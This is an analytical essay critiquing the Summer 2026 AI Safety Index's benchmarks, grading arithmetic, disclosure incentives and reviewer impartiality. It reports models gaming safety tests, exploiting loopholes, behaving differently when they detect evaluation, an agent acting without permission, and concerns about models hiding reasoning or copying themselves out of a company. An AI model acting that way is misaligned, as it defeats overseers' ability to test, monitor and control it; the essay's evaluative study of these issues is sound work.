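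The Current Harms domain is the furthest from existential risk, with the clear exception of its indicator on fine-tuning (further training), which records whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a very large terrorist attack using AI would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. His threshold for such an attack, the same as in California's SB 53, is far below extinction, but an attack with an engineered pathogen might exceed it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released the weights of their frontier models without safeguards that resist tampering. The fine-tuning indicator is one of nine in its domain, so a reviewer who weighted them equally would give it less than 2 per cent of the overall score.

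### What the safety benchmarks measure

Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are sets of benchmarks, standard tests that produce a score for each model:

- HELM Safety has five tests, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), social bias, and whether the model balances caution with helpfulness.
- AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk, drawn from government regulations and company policies. The score is the share of requests that the model appropriately refuses.
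- TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, with more than 30 datasets.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has six tests, which cover attacks on AI agents, dangerous virology questions, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behaviour in text-based games.

The table shows the results, with the virology test listed separately because it is the most directly relevant to catastrophe. The institute labels that test "refusal" but counts lower scores as better, so the figures must be for questions the model did not refuse. Meta had no results.

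| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) | Dangerous virology questions not refused | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | 42.3% | D+ |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | 84.0% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | 99.5% | D |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | 43.9% | F |
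| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | 98.4% | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | 99.5% | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | 100% | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | 100% | F |

Mistral is last on all four sets, but three different companies come first. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 leads AIR-Bench, a test of refusing harmful requests, yet it answered nearly all the dangerous virology questions. It also scored 0.46 on the HELM test of balancing caution with helpfulness, possibly because it refuses many harmless requests. Alibaba Cloud's model, which leads HELM Safety, refused almost none of the virology questions. A model can therefore do well on a broad safety benchmark and still fail a test that matters for biological weapons. The virology test is also limited, because a company can block dangerous requests with filters outside the model or by monitoring users.

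A later set of tests also produced different rankings for different dangers. Whitehead reports that in Gray Swan's tracker, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting instructions hidden by attackers, who succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. But the company's Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the highest rates of exploiting loopholes to score well on a task without completing it, at 62.8 per cent. A grade for the company's "benchmark performance" has to combine the results of these different models somehow.

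Some of the averages in the grading sheets are also doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out its zero for social bias, which would lower the average to 0.70. Its AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than its scores in all four main categories, so it can't be their average. Alibaba Cloud's average on the Center for AI Safety's tests omits the test on attacks against agents. If its model had matched Z.ai's on that test, its average would have worsened from 56.3 to 59.6, and it would have fallen behind Google DeepMind.

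Even correct scores might measure the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. Finally, they calculated:

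capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, between the capabilities score and the safety benchmark score

A correlation of 100 per cent means that the safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, and zero means that the two rankings are unrelated. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The researchers treat anything below 40 per cent as low.

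MT-Bench, a conversation test that people have used to measure alignment, had a capabilities correlation of 78.7 per cent. The figure for Chatbot Arena, an earlier version of the leaderboard that the institute consults to find the most capable companies, was 62.1 per cent. Their correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 per cent. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" on these measures by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

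A benchmark whose scores rise automatically with capability is a particular problem for measuring existential safety. More capable models may make fewer careless mistakes, which is a real improvement, but they also need stronger safeguards because they could do more damage. The benchmark's scores would therefore improve most just when the need for safeguards is growing fastest.

The institute cites the study and says that the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks have low correlations with capability. Low correlations are a good reason to prefer those benchmarks, though researchers at the center led the study and the center also curates the dashboard. The institute makes no such claim for the other three sets. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a benchmark can be unrelated to capability and still be a poor measure of safety. The models they tested ranged from very small to fairly large for 2024,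 so correlations could be quite different among the eight models in the table, which are much more capable and probably much closer to one another.

Newer research examines whether models behave the same way in tests as in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. They drew on anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae.

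The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompts, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test situations matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

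The error may run in the opposite direction for other models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The author, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative. If both results hold up, no fixed adjustment can correct benchmark scores, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the test.

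This also makes the high scores of some Chinese models harder to interpret. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is in the table, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. That doesn't show that Chinese models' scores are too high, and the OpenAI results suggest that some could be too low.

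Fixed tests also cover only the risks that somebody has thought of, as OpenAI pointed out in December 2026, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. This limit matters especially for existential risk, because the systems that the Existential Safety domain is about don't exist yet, so nobody can run a benchmark on them.

### A B+ with an F in Existential Safety

Because the overall score is a plain average of the six domains, a company can make up for almost any weakness in Existential Safety elsewhere. If a company got an A+ in the other five domains and an F in this one, its score would be:

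(5 × 4.3 + 0) ÷ 6 = 21.5 ÷ 6 = 3.58

The overall score is an average of six domains, so a company with no credible plan for keeping control of its most powerful systems could still get a B+. Conversely, a company that got an A+ in Existential Safety and an F in the other five domains could score as low as 4.3 ÷ 6 = 0.72, a D-.

No real company is near either extreme, but the effect is visible in the actual results. Anthropic's D+ in Existential Safety represents a domain score from 1.3 to just under 1.7, which contributes between 0.22 and 0.28 points to its overall score of 2.66. If every reviewer had given Anthropic zero in that domain, its overall grade would still be a C+.

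Averaging the grades makes sense if strength in one area compensates for weakness in another. Good outside testing can partly make up for weak internal testing, but good watermarks don't make up for having no way to stop a dangerous system. The Index could instead cap each company's overall grade at its grade for Existential Safety. On the Summer 2026 results, two companies would then get a D+, one a D and six an F. This would penalize the most serious weakness but make the Index much less useful for comparing companies.

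### The case for breadth

A good argument for including ordinary harms anyway is that catastrophes are too rare to grade, while everyday failures are common and may show how a company handles risk in general. The institute gives a similar reason for its indicator on serious incidents, which it describes as a reality check on what companies say about safety. xAI failed Current Harms partly because of reports that people used Grok to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. The danger was obvious, and other companies had ways to reduce it. If a company can't manage a danger like that, it seems unlikely to manage a subtle one under intense competitive pressure.

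Some everyday incidents also resemble existential risks on a smaller scale. The incident reviewers noted for Alibaba Cloud involved an AI agent acting without permission, which is much closer to loss of control than to most consumer harms. Reviewers credited the company with handling it properly, and that response may be better evidence of preparedness than a document about hypothetical superintelligence.

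A company's record on ordinary harms can easily be a poor guide to how well it would prevent extreme ones, though other industries also use everyday safety records to judge the risk of major accidents. Companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent harms that lead to lawsuits and lost customers, but much weaker ones to prevent a disaster that nobody would survive to sue over. A company might therefore be excellent at preventing ordinary harms and negligent about extreme ones. The number of incidents also depends on how many people use a product, so a company with few users can have a clean record without being careful.

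The grades alone don't show why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades in every domain. These companies may be more careful than the others, they may write better documents about everything, or reviewers' general impressions of a company may influence all the grades they give it.

The Index's breadth is easiest to defend where the same people and procedures handle both ordinary and extreme risks. An employee who is afraid to report a privacy breach will probably also be afraid to report that a model has failed a bioweapons test, so whistleblower protection matters in both cases. A company's use of watermarks is much less clearly related to its ability to shut down a system that is resisting its control.

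## What do the grades show about company practice, and what can graders not see?

The written findings of the Summer 2026 edition show more about company practice than the grades do, because anyone can check the findings against the grading sheets. The main findings on testing are mostly correct, though several need qualifying. They describe the evidence as of 3 June 2026, and companies have since released newer models, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, which they may have tested differently.

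### Trials with people

The Future of Life Institute reports that no company ran a human uplift trial on its assessed flagship model. In such a trial, one group attempts a dangerous task with the model, another attempts it without, and researchers compare the results. One reviewer called the lack of trials "a big threat vector".

Most other tests measure what a model knows or can do by itself, which may be a poor guide to what a novice could do with its help. Google DeepMind treats the link between test results and real-world risk as an open question, partly because written tests do not measure hands-on laboratory skill well.

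The finding covers particular models, and some companies had trial results for earlier ones. Anthropic ran no trial on Claude Opus 4.7 but had run two on Opus 4.6. In one, PhD-level experts tried to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, ran a randomised trial of whether models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with physical laboratory work. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since its GPT-5 system card.

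Google DeepMind is also a partial exception, because it reports a controlled study of whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the institute assessed, could manipulate human participants' beliefs. The odds that participants changed their beliefs were at most 3.6 times as high as without AI, which the company judged to be below its alert threshold. So "no uplift trials" is accurate for weapons but slightly too strong for dangers in general, which include manipulation.

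A trial on an older model can still be informative if it finds a large effect, because a newer model will probably help at least as much. If it finds little effect, the result goes out of date as soon as a more capable model appears.

How much a missing trial matters also depends on what the company assumes without it. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, so it applied its stronger protections. Meta could not rule out a similar danger from Muse Spark and added safeguards. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach the company's first threshold for help with such weapons. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.7 and novel weapons. A trial would be most valuable in the last two cases, because the companies are relying on the model's inability to help.

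### Who checks the companies' tests

The institute also looked for outside experts who check whether a company reported the results of its own safety tests accurately and drew sensible conclusions. The institute wrote in its summary that "almost no company" has a genuinely independent review, but in its grading sheet it marked all nine companies "Not Mentioned". Anthropic has promised outside reviews of its risk reports, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028.

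Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let outsiders run their own tests before release. Those tests can uncover a danger the company missed, but they can't show whether the company reported its own results correctly.

The survey contains a small example of what a review might catch. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests, and that the model card didn't mention them. The grading sheet still lists the company as describing all such changes, because the company selected that multiple-choice answer. Google DeepMind explained that it had described such changes in its fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it considered its last new flagship. The survey appendix also prints the whole answer, including its references to Gemini, in OpenAI's column, apparently by mistake. The changes may well have been trivial, but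 outsiders have only the company's statement to go on, and reviewers who read only the grading sheet would not have known that the model card left them out.

The institute adds that payments from developers limit the independence of outside testers. This applies to only some testers. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, but some decline. The company reported no financial ties to METR, a research nonprofit, or to the British and American government bodies that test AI models. It did not say the same of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, or of SecureBio and Irregular. Google DeepMind pays testers for their time. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results. Anthropic and Meta did not specify their financial arrangements.

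Testing is expensive and someone has to fund it, so payment alone is a weak reason to doubt a tester's independence. The need for repeat business is a stronger one. Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A tester with so few possible customers has a reason to stay on good terms with each of them, even if no single payment depends on a favourable result.

Control over what testers publish may matter more than money. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of what testers found and has the final say over it. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a model after its release, but they need its approval to publish results from tests done before release. OpenAI points to a report in which METR said that the company's review had not changed the report's conclusions. That is reassuring about one report, but readers still can't tell which results testers chose not to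 submit for approval.

Companies also gave testers different levels of access. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind at most turned off the model's safety filters. The model could still refuse, so a tester might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no tester had continuous access for more than three weeks.

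### Testing before internal use

The release date is often the wrong deadline for addressing loss of control, because a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while only employees were using it. OpenAI makes this argument itself. It told the institute that strong hacking ability could remove a key obstacle to such behaviour, and it rates GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity.

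Yet OpenAI also said that outside testers had finished only after broad internal deployment, which the survey defines as many teams having access for normal use. The institute describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, but the institute's own grading sheet shows that Meta said its outside tests had finished before broad internal deployment. The sheet gives no timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing.

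OpenAI's answer shows that it gave many employees access to the model before outside testers had finished. If the testers had found a serious danger late in their work, the model would already have been in wide use inside the company. OpenAI did not say when the outside tests began, how much was left to do when employees got access, or what its own staff had tested by then. It also runs a monitor on its internal coding agents.

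The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. It did not know when Anthropic and Google DeepMind assess those risks, and it made no such recommendation to them. OpenAI's candour may not have lowered its grade, since all three companies got a C+ in Risk Assessment and the institute says OpenAI led the domain. OpenAI's grade was down from a B in Winter 2025, but Anthropic's also fell from a B to a C+. Still, a company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to leave the question about timing blank in the next survey.

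### Whistleblowing policies and records

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has skipped a test or ignored its result. Whistleblowing is therefore one of the few ways outsiders can learn about practices a company prefers to hide. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their whistleblowing policies, though Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in the survey.

The institute's staff scored every company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawing on an international standard, business guidelines and EU law. These are the results for the four highest scorers:

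| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Oversight of the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The companies score well on inviting reports and much worse on what happens afterwards. None of the nine got any points for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for measuring how well its reporting system works.

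These scores partly measure disclosure, because the staff gave zero wherever they had no information. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it hasn't published the policy and didn't answer the survey, and it scored 0.5. Google DeepMind hasn't published its policy either, but it did answer the survey, and it scored 5.6. The scores can't show whether Google DeepMind's policy is actually much better than Mistral's.

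A company may not follow even a good policy. Reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had records inconsistent with their policies. The evidence is clearest for Meta, which obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy. The ruling bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000. An employee thinking of reporting a dangerous model might take her case as a warning, even though it is not about AI safety. The detailed scores hinted at this problem. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits, but zero on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports.

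The other cases are older or more disputed:

- OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason.
- A Google DeepMind engineer says the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work, which Google denies. A British judge rejected a separate retaliation claim by a Google sales employee.
- Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. It accused her of spreading false information.

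A lack of reported cases is also hard to interpret. The staff found no reported whistleblowing or retaliation cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and no recent ones at Anthropic. That could mean employees have nothing to report, managers listen when they do, or everyone is too frightened to speak. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which also had no whistleblowing policy known in any detail. All three got an F in Governance & Accountability, while Anthropic got a B.

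### A silent company and an open one

The institute admits that it can't always tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that its focus on documents may undervalue things like safety culture. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the Winter 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) attributes the gap between the leading companies and the rest partly to "limited disclosure".

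Two hypothetical companies with equally capable models show how much this could matter. Alder tests its models thoroughly before employees use them, pays independent experts to check the tests, and has practised shutting its systems down. It publishes none of this and does not answer the survey. Birch publishes everything, including test results showing that its model gives substantial help with biological weapons. It releases the model anyway, with only a weak filter, and discloses that its internal monitor misses most misbehaviour.

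Alder's sheets would be nearly blank. DeepSeek's sheets had little in them for four of the domains, and it received an F in each, along with a D- in Information Sharing. Suppose Alder gets the same grades there, and a B- in Current Harms because outsiders can test its products. Birch's grades are harder to guess, but these seem plausible:

| | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Overall |
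|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (safe, silent) | F | B- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.57) |
| Birch (unsafe, open) | C | D | C | D | B | A | C (2.17) |

Birch does lose points for what it reveals. The institute's scale for Risk Assessment covers both the quality of a company's tests and whether serious harms are under control, so a reviewer might give a C to excellent tests with alarming results. But Birch still scores far higher than Alder, which is much better prepared.

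Birch could raise its score further by falsely claiming that its filter worked and its monitor caught nearly everything. If those claims raised its grades in Risk Assessment and Existential Safety by one letter each, its overall score would rise to 2.5, a C+. The institute has no way to check such claims unless an employee, an outside tester or an incident exposes them.

Real companies also make claims that graders have to take on trust. Z.ai ticked all five emergency measures in the survey, including a full live drill and tested ways to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. The institute listed "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among the company's strengths. Z.ai may have all five measures in place, but its answers contain no evidence that an outsider could check. OpenAI's answer to the same question was more useful because it cited a publicly known case, its withdrawal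 of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

Companies that check for their own mistakes can also look worse than companies that don't, because they find problems to disclose. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training, which is risky because it can teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

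Companies like Alder are probably rare, because a company with good safeguards can usually gain customers and goodwill by showing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all companies are careful, and that 30 per cent of careful companies stay silent, compared with 80 per cent of careless ones. The chance that a silent company is careful is then:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8) = 27 per cent

Graders would be right to lower their estimate from 50 to 27 per cent, but not to zero. How far they should lower it depends on what the company is silent about. A careful company could easily say whether outside testing finished before broad internal use, so silence on that point is fairly suspicious. Silence about how it guards its model weights is much less suspicious, since careful companies keep that secret too.

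### Is secrecy a failing in itself?

One reply is that Alder deserves its F. If its safeguards fail, people outside the company who never agreed to take the risk could die. They are entitled to evidence of safety, not just the company's assurances, so on this view the burden of proof is on the company. Cumming quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, who wants proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. Russell compares this to the standard for nuclear reactors.

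This is right about what the public should accept. A regulator should refuse a licence to a reactor whose operator won't share its safety analysis, even if the reactor is excellent. Secrecy can also make a company less safe, because if Alder is wrong about its own safeguards, outsiders can't see the mistake and point it out.

But refusing a licence is a decision about who bears the burden of proof, not an estimate of the chance of an accident. Alder deserves its F if the grade means "this company has not shown that it is safe", but the grade is wrong if readers take it to mean "this company is unprepared". The Index's scales encourage the second reading, since they define an F in Risk Assessment as "no credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled".

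Under this argument, companies also don't have to publish everything. A company can meet its obligation by showing sensitive details, such as its tests for biological weapons, to a government or an auditor in confidence. OpenAI says some findings from British and American government testers stay private at the testers' request. An index that relies on public documents and a survey will miss much of that scrutiny.

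Finally, the Index penalises secrecy more than once. Alder would get a D- for Information Sharing, and its silence also accounts for its Fs in four other domains. If reviewers could see Alder's practices and gave it an A in each of those four domains, its score would rise from 0.57 to 3.23, a B, even with the same D- for Information Sharing. The score is therefore a poor guide to what Alder does, even for someone who thinks secrecy should count for more than a sixth of the total.

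Readers can partly correct for this by checking what a low grade is based on. xAI's F in Current Harms reflects reports that its product caused serious harm. DeepSeek's F in Risk Assessment reflects a sheet on which almost every entry is "Not Mentioned", which is much weaker evidence of bad practice.

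## How consistent and impartial are the graders?

Two panels could read the same grading sheets and award different grades. Outsiders can't tell how often that would happen, because the Future of Life Institute publishes only averages and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so readers may question whether its panel is neutral.

### How far the reviewers agree

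A good measure of agreement for the Index would be Krippendorff's alpha, which works with ordered grades and with panels on which not everyone grades everything:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how far apart the reviewers' grades for the same company are. The chance level is the disagreement expected if the grades were shuffled at random among the companies. Alpha is 1 if reviewers agree completely, and about 0 if their grades are no closer together than shuffled ones. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of ratings.

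A high alpha could still hide disagreement about some companies. The companies' overall scores range from 0.33 to 2.66, so reviewers who all put Anthropic far above Mistral would produce a high alpha even if they were evenly split on whether OpenAI is better than Google DeepMind. Readers would also need a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, for each company's grades in each domain. None of the four editions' scorecards includes one. Confidentiality can protect reviewers from pressure by companies whose data, funding or goodwill they may need, but the institute could publish standard deviations without revealing who gave which grade.

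The published totals show that reviewers sometimes disagreed. If the institute rounds scores down, as its totals suggest, at least one reviewer gave Mistral a grade above F in each of at least two domains it failed. At least one other reviewer must have given it an F in each of those domains, or its average would have reached a D-. By the same arithmetic, reviewers split on at least two Fs each for DeepSeek and Z.ai, and at least one for xAI. They therefore disagreed about at least seven of the 18 Fs in the Summer 2026 edition. These disagreements may have been small, since a mix of Fs and D-s could account for them.

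The reviewers' comments also suggest disagreements. Four companies have no safety framework, and the institute says they got some credit in that domain only because they had signed safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic". The institute doesn't mention having reviewers discuss such differences and grade again, as they would in the Delphi study that Alaga and colleagues proposed for their own rubric.

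### OpenAI's drop from C+ to C

OpenAI's overall grade fell between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, and the boundary for a C+ is 2.3. The institute doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain. If there were four, and one of them changed OpenAI's grade in one domain by a full letter, its overall score would change by:

1 ÷ (4 × 6) = 0.042

That is more than the whole drop. A much smaller change would also have kept OpenAI at a C+. If two reviewers had each given a C+ instead of a C in a single domain, OpenAI would have gained 0.6 ÷ 24 = 0.025 points and finished just above the boundary.

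Several other things changed between the two editions:

- Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, who appear on the Future of Life Institute's list of reviewers for Winter 2025, were no longer on the panel. Robert Trager of Oxford joined, which left seven reviewers instead of eight.
- The institute added the indicators on serious incidents and military use.
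- The evidence was almost seven months newer, and the sheets covered GPT-5.5, whereas the Winter 2025 evidence predated even GPT-5.1.
- The staff added summaries of American state laws to the grading sheets.

Any of these could have moved OpenAI's score by 0.03. Suppose five reviewers graded a domain in Winter 2025, and one of them, who then left the panel, gave OpenAI a full letter grade higher than the other four did. That departure alone would have lowered OpenAI's domain score by 0.2 and its overall score by 0.033. The institute could check for this by publishing how the six reviewers who served on both panels changed their grades.

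OpenAI's overall grade lost only its plus sign, but its grades in individual areas changed more. They fell in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety, and stayed the same in Safety Frameworks. Those five changes are more informative about what happened at OpenAI than the change in its overall grade.

A margin of error would make this obvious. Suppose reviewers' grades for a company in each domain have a standard deviation of 0.5, or half a letter grade (an invented figure). With four reviewers, the standard error of a domain score is 0.5 ÷ √4 = 0.25. With six domains and independent errors, the standard error of the overall score is 0.25 ÷ √6, or about 0.10. A conventional margin of error would then be about 0.2 points either way. The true margin could be wider, because a reviewer who is strict in one domain is probably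 strict in others.

By that standard, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is secure, OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind is borderline, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

The largest changes are also too big for one or two reviewers to have caused. xAI lost 0.52 points. With four reviewers in each domain, that is equivalent to a full-letter drop in more than twelve of its 24 grades. Part of the drop could still be due to reviewers having less to read about the company, since xAI answered the survey for Winter 2025 but not the one for Summer 2026.

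Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in the later one. The institute thinks leading companies are retreating from their commitments, and their safety frameworks contain good evidence of that. But a stricter panel would produce the same pattern, and so would two new indicators on which most companies do badly. The published averages aren't enough to separate these explanations.

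The Future of Life Institute's report also contains careless mistakes. The text gives OpenAI the C+ that it had just lost. It says that no company "exceeds C-" in Existential Safety, which is true but odd because the best grade was a D+. The summary refers to eight companies and then names nine. These mistakes don't change any grades, because the institute calculates the scores from the reviewers' letter grades. Errors in the grading sheets are more serious because reviewers rely on the sheets, and some of the benchmark averages there are doubtful.

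### A campaigning organisation as publisher

The institute takes sides on AI policy. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause on training large AI models, which drew 30,000 signatures, as TIME noted in its coverage of the first edition. It also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 71,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and strong public support for it.

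Axios noted in its report on the Summer 2026 edition that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A publisher with strong views can still assess companies fairly, especially if outsiders do the grading. But the institute's staff choose the indicators, and companies earn credit on two of those indicators for cooperating or agreeing with the institute.

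One measure is whether the company answered the institute's survey. This is reasonably easy to defend, because the answers give the public new information, but it would measure openness better if companies got equal credit for giving the same answers to a regulator or another researcher.

The other indicator is whether the company endorsed the October 2025 statement, and it's much harder to defend. A company's leaders could take extreme risks seriously and still oppose a prohibition, for example because they think less careful developers would ignore it. The indicator measures agreement with a policy rather than safety practice. The grading sheet describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition, but doesn't mention that the institute organised it. The institute first used the indicator in the Winter 2025 edition, for which it stopped collecting evidence on 8 November,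 only 17 days after releasing the statement.

The staff found only one company leader among the signatories, Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had also signed. The staff found no signatories at the other five companies.

These two indicators can't have much effect on most of the ranking. If every reviewer weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, a company with full marks on both would score 2 × 4.3 ÷ 10 = 0.86 points higher in the domain than a company with zero on both, and 0.14 points higher overall. The overall difference is far smaller than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. But the two indicators could easily have decided fifth place, which Z.ai took by 0.01 points over Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, whereas Alibaba Cloud did neither.

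The endorsement indicator might also have kept OpenAI from getting another C+. OpenAI's B- in Information Sharing represents a domain score of at least 2.7. If reviewers weighted the domain's ten indicators equally and gave OpenAI zero for endorsement, its average on the other nine would be at least 3.0. Dropping the endorsement indicator would then raise its overall score from 2.28 to at least 2.33. The effect would be smaller if OpenAI received partial credit for its four signatories, as it may have. The indicator can't explain why OpenAI's grade fell, since it was also in the previous edition, but the calculation shows how easily an indicator about the institute's own campaign could change an overall grade.

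### The panel's views and possible conflicts

Some reviewers have publicly taken positions close to the institute's. Stuart Russell signed the superintelligence statement, as RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reported. The Center for AI Safety also lists Russell, David Krueger and Sharon Li as signatories of its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Krueger initiated that statement, according to the institute's biography of him. Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, a youth-led organisation that advocates AI regulation.

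These are opinions rather than financial interests, but they could affect particular grades. For example, one indicator in the Information Sharing domain is how a company engages with safety legislation, and reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53. Someone who campaigns for such laws is unlikely to be neutral about companies that oppose them. The institute doesn't say which domains each reviewer graded, so readers can't check whether Revanur graded Information Sharing.

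The Future of Life Institute says it chose panel members for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. Its account of the method doesn't define a conflict or include individual declarations, so readers can't tell from it whether any reviewer has taken money from the institute, advised it, or worked for a company in the Index. Ties to companies could matter as much as ties to the institute. Trager's biography says that he regularly advises government and industry leaders, without naming them. This work may have nothing to do with the nine companies, and a one-line declaration would clarify whether it does.

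The best defence of the panel is that leaders of some companies it grades have also expressed concern about extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories of the 2023 statement. These companies have little basis for calling a reviewer biased for taking extinction risk seriously. The defence is weaker for Meta, whose leaders hadn't signed, according to the same press release.

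When the Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its index, its president, Max Tegmark, cited the reviewers' "decades of combined experience in AI and risk assessment". Such expertise is a good reason to trust their understanding of a scheming test or a safety framework, but a weaker reason to trust their impartiality, because people who think a danger is negligible rarely spend their careers studying how to prevent it. Any panel of specialists in catastrophic AI risk will therefore probably be more worried than AI researchers in general.

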